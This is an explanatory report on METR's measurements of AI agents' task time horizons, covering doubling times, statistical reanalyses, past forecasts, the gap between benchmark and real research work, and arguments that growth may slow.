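A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents finish sooner than people partly because they can often write a program in one go and have to look up less.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so it won't succeed at every task shorter than its horizon or have an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, six runs would have produced six successes on only one task in 64. The 50% figure therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks. Running the agent again after a failure helps with tasks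 in the mixed group, but does little for those it always fails. A user who has learned which kinds of task an agent handles well can trust it much more on those than the average suggests.

Horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to horizons on other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, maths competitions and programming contests, roughly in line with those on METR's own tasks at the time. On tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. METR also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

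An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a job that fills an eight-hour day. Most jobs depend on knowledge that a newcomer lacks, involve other people, and produce results that a computer can't score. Some work needs much more than 50% reliability. METR points out that when mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a task may not be worth automating until an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work companies can automate, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably get stuck on harder problems that take a person longer to solve.

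People also read too much into small differences between models. On the first suite, METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors said he had "no idea" whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

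It also isn't clear what very long horizons would mean. Nearly everyone who works on a three-year project talks to colleagues and gets feedback from a manager, but the tasks in METR's first two suites involve no such conversations. A three-year horizon could describe an agent that needs as much guidance as a human employee or one that could do the whole project alone, and tests on those suites couldn't show which.

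## How fast time horizons have grown, 2019 to November 2026

The longest 50% horizon METR has measured rose from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to more than 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. That is nearly 15 doublings in a little over seven years, or one every six months on average. Growth has been faster than that since 2024, though changes in METR's tasks account for part of the difference.

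### Horizons of leading models

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 20 minutes |
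| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | over 16 hours | – | – |

The figures for GPT-2 and the 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 come from Time Horizon 1.0. The rest come from Time Horizon 1.1, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported most of them in January 2026. The figures in the last three rows are later. Those for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 include METR's March 2026 correction, which also lowered Opus 4.5's horizon to about 4.9 hours.

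The correction had its largest visible effect on Opus 4.6. METR first estimated that model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after fixing the error in its curve fitting. The 17% drop equals only about a month of progress at the recent pace and is much smaller than the model's confidence interval, which is wide because METR had too few hard tasks left. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated times above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

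METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May, with the 16-hour warning. Its time horizon was beyond the range METR could measure reliably, so the figure has no useful upper limit. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR judged the model "roughly on-trend", partly because of information from Anthropic.

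By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one machine learning task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it. Such judgments are useful, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. In the summer of 2026, METR's chart also still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

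The 80% horizon has recently grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the published 80% figure rose 3.5-fold, from 20 to 70 minutes, while the 50% figure rose nearly eightfold from o3's 94 minutes on the first suite. The change of suite may explain some of this difference, and METR describes the two trends as very similar over the longer run. Still, the 50% trend may overstate the past year's progress at higher reliability.

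### Doubling times and the effect of new tasks

METR has published several doubling times, and they differ by more than a factor of two. In January 2026, METR compared the two suites:

| Period of the fit | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 1.0 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| 2019 to 2025 | 1.1, with 1.0 for the oldest models | 196 days | – |
| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
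| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days | – |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | – |

METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the newer tasks, so both long-run fits use the same horizons for those three models.

On METR's first task suite alone, growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as the long-run rate, and the new tasks raise that to 2.2 times. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the speed-up therefore appears without the new tasks. This share is rough, because METR gives no confidence intervals for the fits since 2024 and used fewer models on the new suite.

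The remaining quarter comes mostly from earlier models scoring lower on the new suite, as a comparison of two models shows. On the first suite, the horizon grew from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, released two years later, or one doubling every 147 days. On Time Horizon 1.1, it grew from 3.6 to 320 minutes, or one doubling every 116 days. GPT-4's lower score accounts for nearly 90% of the difference.

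METR notes that its confidence intervals treat each suite as a fresh sample of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks. The drop from 165 to 131 days is therefore a bigger shift than the overlapping intervals suggest. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the human timings that he couldn't test. If METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the fits show.

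The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was only about half a doubling ahead of the original GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. A trend line that starts in 2024 starts right after this slow stretch, so some of its steepness may come from models catching up to the earlier trend.

Fits to shorter periods are close to useless. After the release of Opus 4.6 but before the correction, *AGI Progress Journal* recalculated the doubling times as 123 days since 2023, 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days for the preceding six months, a rate that would multiply horizons about 260-fold in a year. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, with more models, METR's fit since 2024 on the same suite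 gave 109 days.

In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is much faster than the long-run trend but slower than the 89 days METR had reported in January. METR had changed the tasks again, so the difference from January doesn't establish a slowdown. But METR's published doubling times also don't show that horizons grew faster in 2026 than they had since 2024.

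### Tests for a change of slope

METR first tested the shape of the time-horizon trend using models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But the data ended only six months after the first reasoning model came out, so the test had little chance of detecting a speed-up that began around then.

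A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better, so predicting data that the curve hasn't seen is a fairer test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, did this for four measures: METR's horizons, the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizons and tried eight curves:

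- a single straight line
- a line that may bend once
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- five curves that steepen continuously, the most extreme of them hyperbolic

For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and scored its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also dropped observations to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on any one of them, and prepared the data in four ways.

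Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study provides good evidence against a single straight line but little evidence about what should replace it. The choice matters a great deal for forecasts because two straight lines imply a one-time change to a faster exponential, while a hyperbolic curve implies growth that keeps accelerating until the forecast becomes absurd.

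WeirdML V2 was the only measure that a single straight line predicted best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

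The date of the change is less certain than Epoch AI's best curve suggests. An informal analysis refit METR's data thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the leading models, and recorded when the trend changed. The median date was April 2024, and 90% of the dates fell between January 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that heavier use of reinforcement learning and of inference compute began within the same few months, and there are too few data points to separate their effects.

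Part of the bend may also come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Growth stayed fast after that, when this effect could no longer explain it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to 12 in just under a year, doubling every 97 days. Using the two ends of the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 gives doubling times of 57 and 144 days. Even a doubling time of 144 days is much faster than the 196-day trend.

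The evidence from outside software dates from July 2025, when METR compared nine benchmarks, from mathematics to self-driving, and described their rates of improvement as generally similar to the seven-month doubling. This supports the long-run trend, since such different fields would be unlikely to keep the same pace by chance. The comparison can't confirm the faster trend, because most of the models behind the newer fits came out later.

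There may have been a second speed-up, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the comparison uses the ECI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Across all companies, the ECI of the best models has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, so Anthropic's speed-up may partly reflect it pulling ahead of other developers. A trend fitted to several years of time horizons would also be slow to show a change this recent.

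### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters who expected very rapid growth in 2025 were wrong. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for a jump in progress that year, which he thought might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite then in use. He thought progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. The first model METR measured above eight hours was Opus 4.6, half a year later.

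The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a curve on which each doubling of the 80% horizon takes less time than the last. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Another reader pointed out that the scenario had forecast a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best model scored 75%. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes, less than a third of the curve's value for the end of 2025.

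The *AI 2027* curve seems to have stayed about that far ahead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the curve and estimates converted from ECI scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. Naam's ratios imply that the curve is about three times as high as the ECI-based estimates for the same models, a gap of five or six months at the recent pace. Both are far above the companies' internal figures, but those figures describe much messier work than METR's tasks, so they can't show whether the curve correctly predicted horizons on METR's measure.

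By the winter of 2025–26, forecasts were erring in the other direction. METR's staff were polled when the highest published horizon was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR called on-trend. Only 10 or 12 of them answered each question. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. The implied median was a little over 20 hours, twice what the seven-month trend would have given, and critics thought it far too high. Mythos Preview passed 16 hours with more than half the year to go. The staff were also right to worry about measurement, putting the chance that METR would be able to report a comparable number at about 60%.

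Guesses about the next model were no more accurate. In February 2026, one forecaster's Twitter followers expected time horizons of about 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's first estimates were 14.5 and 6.5 hours, so the followers also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

In January, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The faster trend gives almost the same figure, since three more doublings from 12 hours, at 3.6 months each, reach 96 hours by the end of December. She also doubted that anyone could measure a horizon that long, or that the concept would still mean much for projects that people normally split among a team.

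Naam's conversion from ECI scores puts the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which would mean a 50% horizon well above 100 hours. That agrees with Cotra's revision, but the conversion extends the relationship between ECI scores and time horizons well past the range in which METR could check it. Naam presents the result as an example of what is wrong with such extrapolations.

Forecasts from the *AI 2027* team have since proved too low as well. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI progress there is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The speed-up is also five months ahead of their original scenario, even though that scenario's time-horizon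 curve was running about half a year too fast. The 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from AI, which is much weaker evidence than a time horizon.

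## How well time horizons reflect real work

A time horizon can mislead because METR's estimate is inaccurate, or because it accurately measures something that matters little outside METR's tests. Reanalyses of METR's data have found large uncertainty in individual horizons but much less in their growth rate. It is harder to tell how well the horizons reflect ordinary work, but new data from AI companies suggest that agents do much worse on it than on METR's tests.

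### How much the estimates depend on the analysis

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested how much the results depended on choices that another careful analyst might have made differently. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was so close to the length of the suite's longest tasks that few tasks were left to constrain its curve.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
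|---|---|---|
| Different success curve | down by up to 35% for recent models | up by as much as 100% |
| Private tasks only | down 40% for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | down for most recent models |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | down 10–15% for recent models | smaller change |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | down about 30% for the best models, possibly 0–60% | up about 20%, possibly 0–50% |

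Most of these changes lower the newest models' 50% horizons. Errors in task lengths inflate those horizons through a selection effect, since some tasks rank among the longest in the suite only because someone overestimated their length. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. No data exist for that range, so his estimate is very uncertain.

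Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. A different sample of tasks could easily halve or double a horizon, and running the agents more often on the same tasks wouldn't help much. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian calculated that if repeated runs were independent, a model's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. An extra run mostly repeats the earlier results, so METR needs more tasks.

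The 80% horizons are even less reliable. Barry's alternative curves could double them, and Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's figures are off by about a factor of ten.

### Why growth rates hold up better than levels

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found the growth rate much more certain than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

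An error that affects only the newest models changes the growth rate slightly, because horizons have grown so much. They rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out 21 months later. That is 7.2 doublings, at 2.9 months each. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 30%, Barry's rough correction for errors in task lengths, leaves 6.7 doublings, at 3.2 months each. Even a 60% cut lengthens the doubling time to just 3.6 months.

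Moss's statistical model gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which he considers similar to METR's. But any reanalysis of METR's data uses METR's tasks. METR's two public data releases share 155 tasks, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against treating them as independent replications. *BRIDGE* (2026) provides a better check. It draws on several benchmarks, infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it, and then converts difficulty into human time. It finds that time horizons double about every six months, close to METR's long-run rate.

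Even a reliable estimate of past growth doesn't determine future growth. Moss fitted four plausible curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they estimated how hard each task was for AI and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve rises fairly steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one, so a small improvement in a model can raise its time horizon through most of that flat section.

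Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two approaches give nearly the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend.

Their result matters more for what METR does next, because they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same straight line. If difficulty were flat again between one week and one month, for example, horizons would jump across that range and progress would appear to accelerate suddenly. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply over some range, progress would appear to stall. In both cases the models could be improving at the same rate as before.

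Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's overall ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Readers can therefore treat METR's chart as showing general ability on METR's tasks, labelled in minutes.

OpenAI's o3 scored 66% across METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. A commenter on shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) noted that the nine-point gain from o3 to Opus 4.5 corresponded to a roughly threefold gain in time horizon, and doubted that a human programmer who scored 75% would be three times as good as one who scored 65%. But the nine-point gain also understates the change, because the suite includes many tasks that take people a few seconds and that every recent model can do. Human time, unlike a raw score, at least has a meaning outside the test, because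 employers pay for hours of work.

### Do developers train for the test?

shash42's post mainly argues that METR's tasks are too few and too close to what AI companies already train on. During 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of these tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering, and their topics were public. A developer that bought similar problems from a data vendor could raise its models' horizons, perhaps without meaning to.

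With so few tasks, even a small cluster of failures could distort the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve below its actual results on shorter tasks. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity for safety reasons.

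shash42 also suspected that METR's curve fitting produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the curve with a deliberately crude straight line, and the horizons still grew exponentially. In the employee's view, the trend appears because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of human time and models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. shash42 largely accepted this, but pointed out that the overlap with developers' priorities was the bigger problem. Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* agreed that current measurements were noisy and "very gameable", but thought six years of data and similar trends on other tests made the overall conclusion hard to attack.

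METR has some evidence that developers haven't trained on its actual tasks. Most models' 50% horizons barely change when Barry leaves out the small public part of the suite. The exception is Opus 4.6, which falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, the machine learning research problems. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimization problems, and Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon.

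That makes outright cheating unlikely, but shash42's objection doesn't depend on cheating. Training a model on thousands of programming and cybersecurity problems really makes it better at such problems, including the ones METR keeps private. METR's chart then represents progress fairly in those fields but overstates it in fields where companies can't easily generate training problems.

### Work that a computer can't score

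METR rates its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, ways that real work is untidier than a test. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task scores 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8. METR accepts that its tasks differ systematically from real work.

Automatic scoring can miss a lot even in programming. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix problems in open-source software, and tests check the results. METR's *Notes* summarizes a March 2026 study in which maintainers of such software reviewed changes that had passed the tests. They would not have merged about half of them into their projects.

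A rejection rate like that would greatly shorten a 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours when its work is judged by tests, and reviewers reject half of the work that passes, at every task length. The agent would then produce acceptable work half the time only on tasks where it always passes the tests, so its 50% horizon would shrink to almost nothing. On 12-hour tasks, it would produce acceptable work a quarter of the time. This 25% horizon would double as quickly as the original 50% horizon, as long as the share of rejected work didn't change.

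METR concludes only that benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful agents are when they get no human feedback and no one puts more effort into getting good results from them. Human programmers also revise their work after a review. A rejected change might need five minutes of tidying or a complete rewrite, and that difference matters far more to an employer than the rejection rate.

METR's November 2026 evaluations included tasks further from software, and models did badly on the open-ended ones, such as designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised and welcomed the new tests, but thinks researchers need to do much more. These results are poor evidence about growth rates, because models could get much better at designing evaluations and still score zero if they produced nothing METR would use.

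### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

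A single time horizon for "AI research" would hide the gap between those last two figures, 79% and 25%. If the tasks were equally long and success fell with length as gradually as it does on METR's suite, that gap would correspond to nearly five doublings, or almost a 30-fold difference in time horizon.

In September, OpenAI had released data showing that more than half of the successful tasks rated at four to eight hours of human work over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). Agents working alone must therefore have completed fewer than half of the tasks of that length. Together with the 46% figure, this suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's own research.

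Naam argues that such data show that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, are badly wrong. He converted the ECI scores of the companies' models into 80% horizons, which were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He took Google's internal horizon from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. His other figures imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

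Naam also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, which compares the company's internal work with the estimated horizon of the best model from any developer on 1 September. The 33-fold figure is fairer because it compares model with model, but one of its two numbers is converted from another index, at levels where METR has few or no direct measurements.

The human times may not be comparable either. METR measures how long newcomers take, and in its comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers. If OpenAI rates tasks by how long its own researchers would need, a 12-minute task could take a newcomer one to three and a half hours. That alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. METR's comparison covered only a few problems, so the correction is very rough, but it could account for most of the gap.

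Naam lists another objection from critics, that some real tasks are impossible. People at work ask for things that can't be done as described, while test designers try to remove such tasks. Including impossible tasks makes a big difference at 80% success. An agent might have a 12-hour horizon at 50% success and a 1 hour 45 minute horizon at 80%. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, the agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall to about 15 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

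But impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. In the same example, they would lower the 50% horizon only from 12 hours to about 7. Naam's converted figure for OpenAI's models is about six and a half hours at 80%, assuming he used the same 12-minute internal figure throughout. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about ten times its 80% horizon. Applying that ratio to Naam's figure would give a 50% horizon of more than 60 hours, compared with two or three hours inside OpenAI. That is a gap of more than 20-fold, before allowing for researchers' familiarity with their own work.

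Naam is probably right that agents do considerably worse on real research than METR's chart suggests, but "33 times" is not a good measure of how much worse, because it combines the effects of messier work, unachievable requests, and possibly a different way of timing people.

His claim about growth would be more damaging if it held up. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A constant difference in how the two organizations time people can't explain that, because it wouldn't affect the growth rate. But four months is only slightly more than one doubling at the recent pace. The tasks in real work also change. Researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder problems, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved.

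At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and reached a record in August. Researchers also had much more computing power, as eWeek points out, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its employees regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The models had to find the relevant context and use several tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each averaging 65% on the grading rubric. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title. None met the standard for an employee,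 although those two have the highest ECI scores.

A model can score 65% on a rubric without completing 65% of the tasks. For example, a chart with the right data but the wrong labels might earn most of the points and be unpublishable, yet still save its user an hour. Epoch AI's test is good evidence that models can't yet replace its staff on these tasks, but it doesn't measure how much faster the staff work with the models' help. It also covers only one small research organization.

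Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Test designers often base difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train for the test. All of these could make progress look faster than it is, but they don't rule out rapid progress on real work. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI, and it failed every task. He still expected that to change by the end of the decade.

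### What a continued trend would show

If METR's time horizons keep doubling, agents will complete longer and longer software tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. That alone would matter a great deal, because AI development involves a lot of such work. But longer horizons would not show that an agent could choose a research direction, or that a company could leave it to run a project of the same length.

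What METR's trend implies for messier work depends on how the gap changes over time. If agents' horizons on real research stayed 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, they would lag by five doublings, which is 18 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or about three years at the older seven-month pace. If the true gap were fivefold, after correcting for how the companies time their tasks, the lag would be only 8 to 16 months. METR's chart would then be an early indicator of what agents will soon do at work. If horizons on real work are growing more slowly, as Naam believes, the lag will get longer every year, and no fixed correction to METR's figures will work.

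No record of AI performance on messy work is yet long enough to tell these cases apart. That would take several years of results on the same kinds of real tasks, with human completion times measured the same way throughout.

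## Reasons to expect time-horizon growth to slow

Even on the kind of task METR measures, time horizons may not keep doubling every three or four months. Slower growth in chips and spending could slow the trend, but several arguments for a slowdown would apply even if computing power kept growing at its current rate.

### Reinforcement learning can catch up only once

The best-known argument treats the speed-up since 2024 as a one-time gain:

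1. Horizons sped up because developers put far more computation into reinforcement learning.
2. They could increase it quickly because it started as a tiny share of training compute.
3. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.
4. Horizons will then return to their older pace, one doubling every 196 days.

Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while reinforcement-learning compute starts at 1% of the total and grows 40-fold a year. The reinforcement-learning share then rises tenfold a year and reaches 50% after log₁₀ 50 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months.

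| | Start | After 20 months | Yearly growth during the catch-up | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 100 | 1,060 | 4 times | 4 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 530 | 40 times | 4 times |
| Pretraining and the rest | 99 | 530 | 2.7 times | 4 times |

After that, even giving reinforcement learning the whole budget would only double its share once more. But the slowdown wouldn't undo the earlier gains. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months during the catch-up, they would finish it about 16 months ahead of the old trend and stay that far ahead.

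Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made this argument in May 2025, when reinforcement-learning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put typical reinforcement-learning phases at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with more than 10²⁶ for the largest training runs. At that growth rate, and with total compute growing fourfold a year, the gap would close in 7 to 20 months, between December 2025 and January 2027.

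The second and third steps are hard to dispute. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* also says that reinforcement learning started as such a small share of training compute that developers could scale it up 10- or 100-fold before doubling the total. Better methods could still get more out of each FLOP, but that is true of pretraining too.

The first step is plausible but unproven. Reasoning models have improved faster than others, but Epoch AI acknowledges that developers also began using more inference compute at about the same time.

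The last step is the weakest. Before the catch-up, horizons grew because pretraining grew, with almost no reinforcement learning. In the example, pretraining grows only 2.7-fold a year during the catch-up, because reinforcement learning takes a rising share of the budget. Afterward, both would grow fourfold a year, so horizons might settle into growing somewhat faster than they did before the catch-up.

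In early 2026, one forecaster expected growth to start slowing that year and return fully to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. But growth did not slow in the first few months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, so doubling every seven months would have given about eight hours by April. METR estimated more than 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, released that month. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the pace of the previous two years.

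But a trend fitted over several years is slow to reflect a recent change. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate from January 2024, and horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2025 and every 196 days (about 6.4 months) after that. A straight line fitted to all the models up to November 2026 would still give a doubling time of about 4.0 months. A slowdown that began in the summer of 2026 would barely change the fitted doubling time.

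The slower growth of the 80% horizon gives the catch-up argument some support. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon doubled about every five and a half months, a rate between the old pace and the new one, though the change of task suites may account for part of that.

The argument is weaker if the compute used for reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining early. One commentator thought in the summer of 2025 that it almost had in Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. Horizons then kept growing quickly for at least eight months, so if that estimate was right, something else must have been driving the growth. If the catch-up is ending only now, the argument has hardly been tested. Developers don't publish how they divide their training compute, so outsiders can't tell which is right.

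### Are longer horizons getting too expensive?

Reinforcement learning may also make models more expensive to use, because it teaches them to make good use of longer chains of reasoning, which add to the cost of every task. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's trend might depend partly on rising spending of this kind, since METR tries to measure the best a model can do, whatever the cost. Ord reasons that if the cost per hour of human-equivalent work rises with each new record, the leading agents will become like Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical. The agents that businesses can afford to use would then fall further and further behind METR's trend.

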